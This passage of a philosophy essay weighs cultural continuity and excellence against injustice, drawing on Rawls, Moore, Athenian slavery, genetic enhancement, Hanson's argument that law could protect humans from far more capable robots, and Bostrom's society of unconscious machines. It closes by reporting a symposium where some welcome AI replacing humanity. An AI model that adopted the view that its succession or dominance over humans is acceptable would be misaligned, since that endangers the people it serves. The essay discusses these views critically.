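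In section 50 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes strict from moderate perfectionism. On the strict version, which he associates with Nietzsche, society should arrange its institutions and people's duties to achieve as much excellence in art, science and culture as possible. On the moderate version, which he finds in Aristotle among others, excellence is one of several standards that we have to balance by intuition.

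Perfectionism is more or less moderate depending on how much weight it gives to excellence. Rawls calls it highly perfectionist to claim that Greek achievements in philosophy, science and art justified slavery, assuming the achievements required it, because this lets excellence override strong claims to liberty. A milder perfectionist would only limit the redistribution of wealth for the sake of excellence, putting poor people's basic needs before opera, but opera before the lesser pleasures that people could buy with the money.

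Rawls rejects both versions as principles of justice. He asks what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. They know they may have religious and cultural commitments, but not which ones, and they share no standard for ranking them. If they agreed to maximize excellence, any of them might turn out to be someone whose freedom interfered with it, so they would choose equal liberty instead.

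Rawls also thinks that strict perfectionism gives equal rights very weak support. It would favour equality if extra resources for gifted people produced less and less excellence, but he sees little reason to expect that. Each additional grant to a brilliant physicist might achieve as much as the one before, or more. Giving a few people far greater rights could then produce the most excellence, and a strict perfectionist would not consider this unjust. Rawls is more pessimistic than Hurka about whether perfectionism supports equality.

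He admits that the moderate version is hard to argue against when it gives excellence only a modest weight, but he objects that standards of excellence are too unsettled to guide politics. When people can't show that a behaviour harms anyone, they are tempted to call it degrading and ban it anyway. Citizens may agree to tax themselves for universities and theatres, but the state may not make some people pay for them just because these institutions have intrinsic value.

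Rawls still says that one person's work is often beyond question better than another's, and that we can compare intrinsic values. His argument is about what people may do to each other for the sake of excellence. It rules out enslaving miners to support a theatre, but it doesn't imply that the plays were worthless. Someone who accepts everything in section 50 can therefore still accept premise 3, as long as they don't use the value of the plays to justify slavery.

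Rawls goes further in one remark in the section, writing that satisfying desires that conflict with the principles of justice "has no value at all". A master's satisfaction at being obeyed would then have no value. This claim resembles the conditional reading of continuity, but it applies to welfare, or at least to the satisfaction of wants, and not to works of art.

### How much weight culture would need

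An example shows how much the choice between readings matters. As before, W is total welfare. C is the amount of continuity in a future, and k is the value of one unit of continuity, measured in units of welfare. If humanity goes extinct, W and C are both 0. Future A is a slave-owning society with great art and science, where W is −40 and C is 60. Future B is an equal society where people live well but do less to develop art and science, so W is 50 and C is 10.

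On the additive reading, the value of each future is W + kC. Future A is better than extinction when

−40 + 60k > 0, or k > 2/3.

It is better than the equal future when

−40 + 60k > 50 + 10k, or k > 1.8.

On the conditional reading, if wrongdoing cancels all of A's continuity, A is worth −40 whatever k is.

| k | Future A, additive reading | Future A, conditional reading | Equal future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
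| 0.5 | −10 | −40 | 55 |
| 1 | 20 | −40 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | −40 | 70 |

On an additive view with k between 2/3 and 1.8, the slave-owning society is better than nothing but worse than the equal future, which is probably what most admirers of Athens believe. If k were above 1.8, they would have to prefer Athens with its slaves to a decent society with fewer masterpieces. Nietzsche gives W almost no weight, so for him k has no real upper limit.

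Applying Rawls's remark about unjust desires would change the first figure. Suppose A's −40 is the sum of 30 for the masters and −70 for the slaves, and 20 of the masters' 30 is pleasure in domination. If that pleasure counts for nothing, W falls to −60, and A is better than extinction only if k is greater than 1. Rawls rejects adding up welfare in this way, so the calculation only borrows his idea.

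The result also depends on how much of C the wrongdoing cancels. If k is 1, future A is better than extinction as long as more than 40 of its 60 units remain. A defender of the additive reading can therefore concede that some projects in a slave society lose value, and a few such examples aren't enough to establish the conditional reading.

### Whether wrongdoing cancels or outweighs

G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) inspired Bell, offers a way to describe these cases that fits neither reading exactly. He argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. A crime is bad, and so is the pain of punishment, but he thought a crime followed by punishment might be less bad than the crime alone. He also held that enjoying cruelty is a great evil, even though it contains pleasure.

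Moore thought a part keeps its own value when it joins a new whole, so a tragedy that is good in itself is just as good in a slave society. But a society whose enjoyment of tragedies depends on slavery may be bad as a whole, in addition to the suffering in it. If h is this extra badness, future A is worth −40 + 60k − h. When k is 1, A is better than extinction only if h is less than 20.

In "Two Kinds of Organic Unity", Hurka separates Moore's idea from the idea that parts themselves gain or lose value depending on their surroundings. If h equals 60k, future A is worth −40 on both Moore's account and the conditional reading. But on Moore's account, someone who admires *Antigone* is right about the play and should condemn the society around it, while on the conditional reading the play has lost its own final value, so the admirer is mistaken.

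The conditional reading seems mistaken here. Learning that Sophocles grew up on the proceeds of forced labour should change our opinion of his family and his city, but it isn't a reason to think that Antigone's speech to Creon is less well written. Similarly, a violin sounds no worse for being stolen, even though the thief has no right to it and a decent audience might walk out of his recital.

Euripides's *Trojan Women* is an even clearer case. The play, about captives waiting to learn which Greek will own them, was first performed in spring 415 BC. A few months earlier, the Athenians had captured the island of Melos, killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery. Scholars dispute whether Euripides had Melos in mind. Either way, slavery didn't make the play less valuable, and there is something horrible about slave-owners weeping at it and then going home. Moore's account can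 explain both judgements, because the play is good but the scene in the theatre as a whole is bad.

Moore's idea also counts against a purely additive view. Continuity is a property of a long sequence of writers, performers and readers, so anyone who gives it final value already thinks the sequence has value beyond that of its parts. If a sequence can gain value from the way its members build on each other's work, it seems arbitrary to deny that it can also lose value when that work depends on slavery.

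Science done on unwilling subjects differs from tragedy because the wrongdoing is the method. The Roman writer Celsus reports that two Greek doctors in Alexandria, Herophilus and Erasistratus, cut open living criminals whom the kings had sent them from prison. Some historians doubt the story. The two men made great advances in anatomy, including discoveries about the nerves and the heart. If they learned some of this from living prisoners, what they learned would still be true and worth knowing. But we couldn't describe their achievement in learning it without describing the killing.

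Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) helps to explain why. She argues that an achievement is a difficult process through which someone competently brings about a result, and that much of its value lies in the will and reason exercised in meeting the difficulty. A cure for a disease has value as a product, but climbing a hard mountain may be a worthwhile achievement even if it produces nothing useful.

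On such an account, wrongdoing can make an achievement smaller by making it easier, so the explanation needn't appeal to morality. Finding out how the nerves work without hurting anyone is extremely hard, and a doctor who experiments on prisoners by force avoids much of that difficulty. A climber who took a helicopter most of the way up would have achieved less for a similar reason. This doesn't apply to every case, since some cruel experiments are also very difficult.

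Bradford's account faces a problem when the aim is evil, because planning an atrocity can take as much will and reason as writing a symphony. She discusses this problem in "Evil Achievements and the Principle of Recursion". The principle, which Hurka has also defended, is that loving or pursuing what is good is itself good, and loving or pursuing what is evil is itself evil. On this principle, a skilful torturer's dedication makes things worse.

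In an ancient legend, the Athenian bronzesmith Perilaus made a hollow bull for the Sicilian tyrant Phalaris, who could roast a man inside it while pipes turned the screams into bellowing. The bull may have been superb metalwork, but it would be strange to think a future was better because the craft of making such bulls had been passed down and improved over ten generations. The conditional reading seems right here. The tradition exists to do evil, so its survival has no final value for the suffering to outweigh.

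So the additive and conditional readings each fit some projects. When wrongdoing only funds a project, as it did for tragedy, the project keeps its value and the injustice counts against the society as a whole. When wrongdoing is the project's method, what people learn keeps its value, but their achievement in learning it loses some or all of its value. When wrongdoing is the aim, the project has no value.

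Athenian courts generally admitted a slave's evidence only if it had been obtained by torture, though historians disagree about how often such torture took place. Jury trial didn't depend on this rule, so the rule could lose all its value without jury trial losing its value too, much as Cohen's exemption for injustice would allow.

Suppose we divide future A's 60 units of continuity into three parts. Tragedy, philosophy and geometry make up 45 units and count in full. Anatomy makes up 10 and counts for half, because we still value the discoveries but no longer admire how people made them. The remaining 5 are techniques for catching and punishing slaves, which count for nothing. The total is then 50. Future A now beats extinction only if k is greater than 0.8, instead of 2/3, and beats the equal future only if k is greater than 2.25, instead of 1.8. If the whole is bad in some further way,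 both thresholds rise again.

One objection is that few projects fall neatly into one group. Slaves helped build Athenian temples, so forced labour was part of the method there as well as a source of money. It still seems wrong to say that a column is less beautiful because a slave carved it. A better test may be whether we could remove the wrongdoing without changing anything we admire about the project. The column passes this test because free workers could have carved it, but Perilaus's bull fails because nobody could have made it for an innocent purpose.

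### Whether Athenian art needed slavery

That test raises a historical question that Rawls set aside when he assumed that Greek achievements needed slavery. Nietzsche's argument for this assumption has a gap, because artists who don't grow their own food need other people to produce a surplus, but those people don't have to be slaves. If each free farming household produces 5% more than it eats, twenty households can support a family of poets the size of their own by buying tickets or paying taxes. If better tools raise the surplus to 20%, five households are enough. Slavery lets the poets take more from each household, and without their consent, but the surplus is possible without slavery.

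The surviving accounts for the Erechtheum, a temple on the Acropolis, list who worked on it near the end of the fifth century BC. Of the 86 workers whose status historians have identified, 24 were citizens, 42 were resident foreigners and 20 were slaves. Slaves and free men did similar skilled work for similar daily pay, though the owners presumably kept most of what their slaves earned. So free people did most of the work on one of the finest Greek buildings. The accounts don't show where the city's money came from, but some of it came from silver that slaves had mined and from tribute that Athens demanded from its allies.

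Sparta's citizens were at least as free from manual work as rich Athenians, because they lived off the labour of helots, an unfree population who probably outnumbered them several times over. Yet the historian W. S. Ferguson observed that Sparta had nothing remotely comparable to Athens to show for its citizens' devotion. So leisure based on forced labour was not enough to produce great art, though Athens may still have needed it.

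Later history counts more directly against Nietzsche, who predicted that modern people would perish through the lack of slavery. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888, and composers, novelists, film-makers and physicists have kept producing new ideas since then. A follower of Nietzsche could reply that badly paid workers took the slaves' place. That may be partly true, but it broadens "slavery" to include conditions that shorter hours and better wages could reduce without sacrificing the arts.

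On the conditional reading, great art never justifies the slavery behind it, whether or not the art needed slavery. If Athenian art didn't need slavery, the reading gives no reason to dismiss the art, but the art doesn't excuse slavery either. If the art did need slavery, someone who accepts the reading would say that this dependence deprives the art of its final value, so the art can't excuse slavery in this case either.

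On the additive reading, great art and science could still outweigh the harm of slavery, so it matters what we compare the society with. It is fairer to compare slave-owning Athens with an Athens that employed free workers and perhaps produced a little less than with a world without the Parthenon or Plato, which is the comparison its admirers usually make. If the Athens with free workers had a W of 30 and a C of 50, slave-owning Athens would be better only if −40 + 60k > 30 + 50k, which requires k to be greater than 7.

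## An enhanced ruling class and its unenhanced subjects

The Princeton geneticist Lee Silver imagined a society in which class differences would be genetic. Moving between classes would be much harder than in ancient Athens, where an owner could free a slave in a day without any change to the slave's body. Silver told the story in his book *Remaking Eden*, and *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998) sets the scene in Washington in May 2350.

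A tenth of Americans in this story are "GenRich", meaning they carry synthetic genes, and each generation adds new ones to those it inherits. Everyone else is a "Natural". GenRich scientists descend from bright scientists of the twenty-first century, and there are GenRich athletes, musicians and businessmen too. The GenRich control the economy, the media and the knowledge industry, while Naturals do low-paid service work or manual labour. Hardly any families still move up. Few GenRich marry Naturals, 90% of the couples who do are infertile, and biologists expect two separate species by the end of the millennium.

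Silver thinks parents who want happy and successful children would divide humanity through millions of separate choices, without anyone planning it. He thinks Huxley was wrong about who would use the technology, because in *Brave New World* the state uses it to breed people for their places in society. He also doubts that governments could stop parents, since a small business could run a genetics clinic, whereas a nuclear weapon costs billions and needs materials that states control.

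Much of human culture survives in Silver's America. Its laboratories have better scientists than ever before, and professional baseball continues, though no Natural could hope to play it. State schools also survive, but their funding has fallen for three centuries, and they teach Natural children only the basic skills needed for the jobs open to them. A labourer's daughter at a twentieth-century state school had at least some chance of finding out that she could be a physicist, but in 2350 nobody at the school is trying to find out whether a child like her could be one.

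Silver never mentions the Naturals losing the vote. They outnumber the GenRich nine to one, so if they still have the vote, they could use it to get better schools. Presumably the GenRich use their money and newspapers to prevent that. Equal citizenship, meaning that every adult can vote, sue, stand for office and get a hearing on the same terms, might then remain in law while doing the Naturals little good.

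### Fukuyama on superior political rights

Francis Fukuyama expects the enhanced to go further and change people's formal political rights. His essay *Nietzschean Endgame*, published in *Reason*, responds to Gregory Stock's book *Redesigning Humans*. By Fukuyama's account, Stock predicts that parents will enhance their children for different talents until humanity splits into distinct groups, yet seems to assume that liberal democracy will survive. Fukuyama sees no reason why it would. A child without musical enhancements who wanted to be a musician would have to compete with a subspecies of musicians. And if the enhanced were superior in their genes as well as their schooling, they might well demand superior political rights.

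Fukuyama thinks people believe in equality partly on faith and partly because the evidence supports it. In 1776, Americans denied political rights to women and black people, claiming they were too emotional or too stupid. Later evidence discredited those claims. But if enhancement created large inherited differences, the evidence would count against equality, and he thinks there would be "no theoretical or practical reason" to keep the principle of universal equality.

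Equal rights depend less on equal abilities than the fear of an enhanced ruling class suggests. A Nobel laureate today has the same single vote as someone who failed every exam at school. Reason's *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy* traces political equality to the Enlightenment idea that nobody has access to absolute truth, and so nobody has the right to impose their values on others. Being much better at physics wouldn't give enhanced people that access, so it wouldn't give them that right either.

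Fukuyama could still be right about what would happen. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), most ordinary members of slave-owning societies would have rejected the idea that all adults have equal moral status. Defenders of slavery usually appealed to natural differences. Aristotle, for example, thought some people were "natural slaves" because they lacked foresight and the ability to deliberate. Enhanced rulers would have a real difference to appeal to, whereas the differences cited to defend slavery were imaginary or greatly exaggerated.

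### Whether there is a rank above persons

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, and one being can have a higher status than another. Most people think a person's interests count for more than a sheep's. If enhanced humans likewise had a higher status than other people, their demand for superior rights might even be justified.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could give people a higher moral status than the unenhanced. He treats personhood as a threshold. On the account he favours, a person is a being who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them in turn. Anyone who can do this has the same moral status, however well or badly they do it, just as a sixty-year-old is no more a legal adult than a twenty-year-old. Enhancing a person's reasoning would therefore make them more capable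 without raising their moral status.

Gray (2020) reports in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* that Stan Husi has objected to thresholds of this kind. Husi asks why adding some amount of rationality should never raise a being's status if taking away the same amount can lower it a great deal. Buchanan's emphasis on accountability suggests an answer. A being has to understand promises to be bound by one, but understanding them faster than other people doesn't make a promise more binding.

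Nicholas Agar, who also feared that enhancement would make people lose valuable human experiences, thinks a higher moral status is possible. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (Agar, 2012) answers three objections. One is that nothing lies beyond a threshold. Agar replies that some thresholds have higher ones above them. A language school may put students with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced one. Similarly, all existing people could share one moral status and still have a higher one above them.

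The next objection is that nobody may sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, so no being could have more protection than a person already has. Agar borrows a reply from Jeff McMahan, who thinks this protection comes in degrees. For example, it may be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a whole town. Even if we may sacrifice an ordinary person to save a certain number of lives, it might be wrong to sacrifice a "post-person", a being of higher status, to save the same number.

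The hardest objection to a higher moral status is that nobody can say what would qualify a being for it. Agar thinks we should expect this, because if the qualification is a way of reasoning, anyone who really understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the higher status. He thinks we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, much as he accepts on the word of mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1. He thinks such beings would probably recognize a higher status, because rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, and it would be surprising if no possible mind above ours, in an unlimited range, had more still.

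This last argument is weak, though Agar claims only moderate strength for it. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can give and ask for reasons. Each of these is a new kind of capacity, whereas enhancement, as Silver describes it, mostly gives people more of what they already have. Deference is also much riskier here than in mathematics, because enhanced rulers would gain a great deal from a higher rank, while mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999… equals 1. Agar's requirement that the rulers be sincere is not much of a safeguard, since many slave-owners were probably sincere too.

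### Why Agar would not create post-persons

Agar assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary people exactly as they deserve, and he thinks this would still be terrible for ordinary people. He doesn't conclude that enhanced people should rule.

Doctors are not allowed to perform lethal experiments on one person to find even a very valuable treatment for others. Agar considers two explanations. One is that persons can reason about what to do, which would remain true whoever else existed. The other is that persons have the highest status of anyone involved, which would stop being true once post-persons existed. He prefers the second, because we already feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on rhesus monkeys to help human patients. Post-persons might experiment on us for the same reason, and we would make good subjects because they would be descended from us. We probably wouldn't get much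 in return. A doctor who put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for an expensive Parkinson's treatment would meet fierce opposition, even though monkeys had suffered to make the treatment possible.

So Agar thinks the wrong would be creating post-persons, not what they did afterwards. He argues that nobody has a duty to create beings whose needs would take precedence over everyone else's. He compares the risk to climate change, where a moderate chance of a very bad outcome is enough to justify prevention.

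Several philosophers replied in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Hauskeller (2013), in *The moral status of post-persons*, argued that there isn't enough reason to expect enhanced people to have a higher moral status. Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, granted that they might have one, but disputed that the consequences would be bad enough to make a moderate risk unacceptable. Thomas Douglas (2013), in *The harms of status enhancement could be compensated or outweighed*, argued that if post-persons cured most diseases and shared the cures, ordinary people might gain more than they lost, and that even if they didn't, the gains to others could outweigh their losses. Robert Sparrow, however, called Agar's conclusion "eminently sensible" in *The perils of post persons*.

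In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) suggests that we should also look at how protection from harm is distributed among all beings. Ordinary people might have less protection than before without the overall distribution being worse, though this would be little comfort to a Natural on the operating table.

Gray reverses the dispute by arguing that enhanced people would have a lower moral status than ours. He thinks status should depend on vulnerability, and that enhanced people will gradually gain direct control over their own minds, which would make them harder to hurt. They might, for example, use implants to turn down pain or to feel calm at will. His view seems a better account of who needs help than of who has rights. Robbing a woman wouldn't become more acceptable because she had trained herself to bear pain.

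On the conditional reading of continuity, this dispute affects whether a medical tradition that depends on lethal experiments on Naturals could have value. If Buchanan is right, the tradition fails any condition that rules out serious wrongdoing. If Agar is right about rank, the experiments might be permissible, and the tradition could pass. A defender of enhanced rule who argued this way would need to appeal to a higher status that, by Agar's own account, no ordinary person could understand. Agar also thinks it was wrong to create the researchers, so the tradition would still have a serious wrong in its history.

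Buchanan's view doesn't guarantee equal citizenship either. According to Gray, Buchanan worries mainly that the enhanced might cooperate in ways other people can't. Bridge players may reasonably leave out people who can manage only Go Fish, a simple children's game. Similarly, the enhanced might exclude other people from political life or make decisions for them, as we do for severely disabled people. Everyone would have equal moral status, but the enhanced would have more rights.

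The comparison with cards makes exclusion look less harmful than it would be. People who can't play bridge can play something else, but the Naturals would have to obey their country's laws even if enhanced lawyers made them too complicated for anyone else to understand.

### Whether the two groups could live together

Nick Bostrom is more hopeful. In "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), he argues that posthumans could have dignity without taking any away from humans, whether "dignity" means a moral status that people have just by being who they are or a kind of nobility that some people have more of than others. Societies have gradually extended full moral recognition to people they once excluded, and Bostrom thinks they could extend it again.

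Some critics feared that posthumans would see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter. Bostrom replies that some groups have always been tempted to treat others this way, and that modern societies restrain them through laws that don't depend on everyone having equal abilities. Strong and brilliant people already live peacefully among people who are neither. But today's brilliant people don't form a hereditary class, and most of their children are less brilliant than they are. The GenRich that Silver imagines marry each other, attend the same schools and own the newspapers. Bostrom shows that peace between people of unequal ability is possible, but not that it would survive if the stronger group also controlled the institutions that keep the peace.

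Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, questions whether a separate class of "superhumans" would arise. Any two people differ at about 3 million places in their DNA, and a human and a Neanderthal would differ at about three times as many. Kornienko suggests that a superhuman species would have to differ from us at some 6 million places, and doubts that even this would be enough. If enhanced families added 1,000 new changes in every generation and never lost any, the extra 3 million would take 3,000 generations, but only about fourteen generations separate Silver's readers from his GenRich. Humans and Neanderthals had fertile children together even after their ancestors had been apart for hundreds of thousands of years. Kornienko concludes that a separate species would require a totalitarian regime that controlled reproduction, not just access to genome editing.

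Silver's mechanism might work faster than this, because he expects people to use artificial chromosomes, which could conceivably interfere with fertility without millions of separate changes. But his forecast that free choice alone would split the species within a thousand years looks doubtful, since people tend to fall in love with the people around them.

But an enhanced class could dominate other people without becoming a separate species. In Silver's story, the GenRich have closed off the good schools and professions before anyone notices the infertility. Athenian masters and their slaves belonged to the same species. Kornienko also argues that people with enhanced traits wouldn't necessarily cause a social catastrophe, but that claim is much weaker than the one about species and doesn't answer most of Fukuyama's worry.

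### Hanson's case for law

In *The Case for Enhancing People*, Bailey (2011) says we already have the political and social institutions that would let enhanced and unenhanced people live together in peace. The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to think so in *Prefer law to values*, on Overcoming Bias, although he was writing about robots. Most of his students wanted future robots to be weak and low in status, while experts at a workshop cared more about giving them the right values. Hanson thinks both groups focused on the wrong thing.

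If you had to move abroad, you would probably want a place where you could earn a living, buy what you needed and not worry much about theft or murder. You probably wouldn't look for a country of short, sickly people, or choose one by studying surveys of its citizens' values. If you were retiring there, you would need the locals to respect your property, but not to value your skills. Hanson thinks people will be in much the same position once robots are vastly more capable than they are. People could live comfortably on what they own if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

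This is the best argument that continuous law could protect a weaker group, because it doesn't depend on the stronger group being kind. Even if the GenRich found Naturals tedious and morally inferior, they would have a selfish reason to leave a Natural's farm alone, as long as they needed secure property in their dealings with each other and the same rule covered everyone.

Hanson acknowledges that people in a democracy might worry that large numbers of immigrants would vote to overturn the law under which they prosper, or that unhappy immigrants would revolt. A commenter on the post added that markets have been fair only where people stopped the elite from cheating, so a good law must also prevent anyone from centralizing power. The commenter thought competition among many robots might prevent this, much as rivalry among human elites once helped to end feudalism.

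The comparison with retirement is also limited because retired people need their savings to last for twenty or thirty years, while Naturals would have children and grandchildren who needed an income too. A family fund of $1 million that paid out 3% a year would give two people $15,000 each. If the family grew to six, each person's income would fall to $5,000 unless somebody could still find paid work.

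### Testing a property rule

Suppose a rule forbids taking land without the owner's consent, and at first it applies to both classes and nobody can make exceptions. To seize the Naturals' farms, the GenRich would have to abandon the rule altogether. If secure property is worth 1,000 to the GenRich as a group and the farms are worth 50, seizing them would leave the GenRich worse off, so the farms are safe. Hanson's argument works here even if every GenRich landowner despises the farmers.

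The rule protects Natural farmers from theft but not from poverty. If enhanced farmers grow ten times as much per acre, prices will fall and many Naturals will have to sell their land. Each sale will be lawful, and a court that upholds it will be applying the same rule to everyone.

Now suppose that the GenRich control the legislature and can amend the rule. They don't have to abandon it. They can just add that it doesn't cover land owned by Naturals. Let V be the value of secure property to the GenRich, L the value of the farms, c the cost of passing the amendment and q the chance that the exception will later spread and destroy the rule for the GenRich too. Amending the rule pays when

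L > c + qV.

If V is 1,000, L is 50, c is 1 and q is 1%, the amendment loses 11 and gains 50. The gain would exceed the loss for any q below 4.9%.

A genetic difference is likely to make q small. Rich people who let the state seize poor people's land have some reason to worry, because they or their children might become poor. But no GenRich child will become a Natural, and a court could use a blood test to determine exactly whom the exception covers. So the shared interest in secure property that Hanson relies on is weakest where the two groups are easiest to tell apart.

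Two things could still save the farms. In Silver's story, each generation adds new enhancements, so people with last century's genes might fear that the line would move to exclude them. If that raised q to 5%, the amendment would cost 51 and no longer be worth it. The GenRich might also become so rich that a few farms wouldn't justify even a tiny risk to their own property. If V were 10,000 and q stayed at 1%, the amendment would cost 101. Hanson expects the future to be very rich, so this second point supports him unless the farms' value grows just as fast.

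A constitution can also protect the farms by raising c. In South Africa, the Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Africans from buying land in most of the country. In 1917 the highest court held that the restriction couldn't apply in the Cape Province, because land could qualify a man to vote there and the constitution protected that vote. Only a two-thirds majority of both houses of Parliament, sitting together, could remove this protection. In 1936 the government got the majority it needed and took Black voters in the Cape off the common roll. Parliament extended the land restrictions to the province the same year. White farmers' titles stayed as secure as before, and judges still interpreted them with the help of seventeenth-century Roman-Dutch writers.

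The Cape's Black landowners kept their protection as long as the stronger group couldn't easily change the rules. This suggests that legal continuity protects weaker people only if they keep some power over how the law changes, through votes, vetoes or courts that the rulers can't override. Fukuyama expected the enhanced to take away equal citizenship, which gives people that power.

### Form and purpose

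An institution keeps its form if its offices, procedures and texts continue, and its purpose if it still does what made it worth having. The state schools of 2350 have kept some of their form but lost most of their purpose.

Courts could also lose one of their main purposes while continuing to operate. Suppose the GenRich pass a law that no Natural may sue a GenRich without permission. Judges would still sit, lawyers would still cite nineteenth-century cases, and the opinions might be the most brilliant ever written. But the courts would no longer let any citizen make any other citizen answer for a wrong, a purpose very close to the mutual accountability that Buchanan places at the centre of personhood.

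Universities are different because they have at least two purposes. If they admit only GenRich students, they no longer give every able person a chance to learn, but they can still do research, and a physics department might do it better than ever.

A defender of the GenRich might say that equal citizenship is a fairly recent purpose, and that GenRich judges who abandon it are returning to an older tradition. In thirteenth-century England, the royal courts protected the land of free men but wouldn't hear a villein's claim to land against his lord. But continuity includes developing what one inherits. Later generations developed English law in large part by opening the courts to everyone, and judges who close them again undo that work.

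The argument from continuity works only if institutions keep their purpose. Its first premise is that law, among other projects, is worth having for its own sake. This is plausible if "law" means people holding one another to account under shared rules, but the GenRich haven't continued that practice. They have continued law if the word means only the robes and the precedents, but hardly anyone thinks those are worth having for their own sake. The argument seems to work only if "law" changes meaning between the first premise and the second.

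A fine legal opinion may have intellectual beauty whoever benefits from it, but we value a proof in number theory in the same way, and a society could get that from mathematicians without running any courts. So the second premise may well be true of a GenRich physics department, but it is false of the state schools. Whether it is true of the courts depends on whether a Natural can still sue a GenRich landlord and win.

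## Institutions that continue with no one to benefit

The courts and laboratories of Silver's America still benefit the GenRich, whatever they do to Naturals. Nick Bostrom describes a society whose institutions benefit nobody because no one in it is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. He imagines it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and *Superintelligence* (2014) as having an economy far richer than ours and technology more intricate than anything on Earth today.

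Under cruel rulers, we have to weigh continuity against suffering. In Bostrom's society nobody suffers or is happy, so total welfare is zero and any value must come from something else. On the additive reading, this future is better than a dead planet if it carries on our science and law, which most people would probably find hard to believe.

### How competition could remove consciousness

Bostrom imagines how such a society could arise without anyone choosing it. People have uploaded their minds to computers and have to compete for work. An upload who is slow at arithmetic can buy a module that does it faster. Later there are modules for memory, planning and negotiation, all built to common standards so that firms can combine them cheaply. An upload who keeps a complete mind costs more to run and loses business. If consciousness depends on how a whole mind fits together, it could disappear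 during this process even as the work improved.

In another version, the workers keep whole minds but give up play, humour, music and parties. Humans may have evolved a taste for these things partly because they were a way to show off qualities such as health, which a good dancer probably has. But Bostrom points out that professional lenders already trust a borrower's accounts more than an expensive watch. If auditors could inspect a mind directly, nobody would need to dance to prove anything, and dancing would only take time away from work.

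Even a small recurring expense can greatly reduce a group's share of wealth over time. Suppose half of all wealth belongs to people who reinvest everything and earn 5% a year, and the other half to people who spend some of their income on music, so their wealth grows by only 4%. After 100 years the music lovers own about 28% of the total, and after 500 years less than 1%. But they are still much richer than when they started. To die out, they would also have to lose out in competition for something scarce, such as land or energy.

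A future without play could still contain welfare, which would fall to zero only if no one were conscious. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, asks whether a typical emulation, a copy of a human mind running on a computer, would enjoy constant work or suffer from it. He warns against answering by imagining how we would feel if we could never see our families again, because an emulation might feel quite differently. A world of tireless workers who loved their jobs would contain a great deal of happiness, even if few of us would want to join them.

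The weakest step is the assumption that unconscious systems would need fewer resources. Nobody knows how many resources consciousness requires, or whether a mind could do everything a human mind does without it. This outcome also requires competitors, and Bostrom thinks a world that could coordinate its policies might prevent it by rewarding the wasteful activities we care about. But the value of a society of unconscious systems doesn't depend on how likely it is.

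### Beauty that nobody sees

Philosophers had argued about a simpler version of this question a century earlier. Henry Sidgwick thought nothing is good except in relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling. He believed no one would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if nobody could ever contemplate it.

G. E. Moore disagreed in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), which quotes Sidgwick's argument at length. Moore asks us to imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and another that is a heap of filth. No human has ever lived, or could live, in either. Moore still thinks it is better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we should produce it as far as we can if nothing better is possible. If he is right, something can be good without affecting anyone's mind.

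We can't carry out Moore's experiment quite as he describes it, because imagining the two worlds makes us their spectators. It is therefore hard to tell whether we prefer the beautiful world for its own sake or because we like picturing it and feel disgust at the filth. Moore also compares beauty with ugliness rather than with nothing, so someone could agree with him because they think an ugly world is worse than nothing, without thinking that an unseen beautiful world is better than nothing.

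Moore conceded most of the point in *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, where he says that beauty nobody is aware of has a value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, readers contested his claim about the unseen world more than almost anything else in the book, and he implicitly gave it up in *Ethics* (1912) by holding that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness.

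Even Moore's original claim would do little to show that continuity has value, because the mountains in his imagined world don't continue anyone's project. If unseen beauty counts, a planet that has gone back to forest may well be better than one that unconscious machines have covered with factories, so his argument could favour extinction over Bostrom's society. John Maynard Keynes, whom the encyclopedia quotes, remarked that Moore's chief goods were timeless states of contemplation, largely unattached to "before and after". Moore also saw no value in achievement as such. Continuity consists entirely of relations between before and after, so its defenders need a theory of value other than Moore's.

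### Value to someone

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz went further than Sidgwick in tying value to people. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he held that whatever makes a thing good or bad ultimately comes from its actual or possible contribution to human life and its quality. Because possible contributions count, a text can have value even while nobody is reading it. A papyrus with part of Sophocles's play *The Trackers* lay in an Egyptian rubbish heap for well over a thousand years, but people could still have read it, and they eventually did after archaeologists dug it up. Moore stipulates that nobody could ever see his beautiful world, so on Raz's principle its beauty has no value.

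Raz didn't think this made art a mere tool. A life with music is good partly because of the music, as a meal is good partly because of the food, so music can be worth having for its own sake even though the full explanation of its worth ends with people's lives. Someone who agrees with him can accept premise 1 of the argument for enhanced rule, that human projects have final value, and still reject the conclusion that they give a future value apart from anyone's welfare. That conclusion requires the projects to be worth having however people fare, which is a different claim from their being worth having for their own sake.

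The journalist Sigal Samuel makes a similar point more bluntly in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), arguing that value is "always value to someone" and that humans are valuable to us. She was responding to a New York symposium she attended for people who think AI could be a worthy successor to humanity. One researcher from a large AI company had told her he could accept human extinction because AI companies had trained their systems on human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

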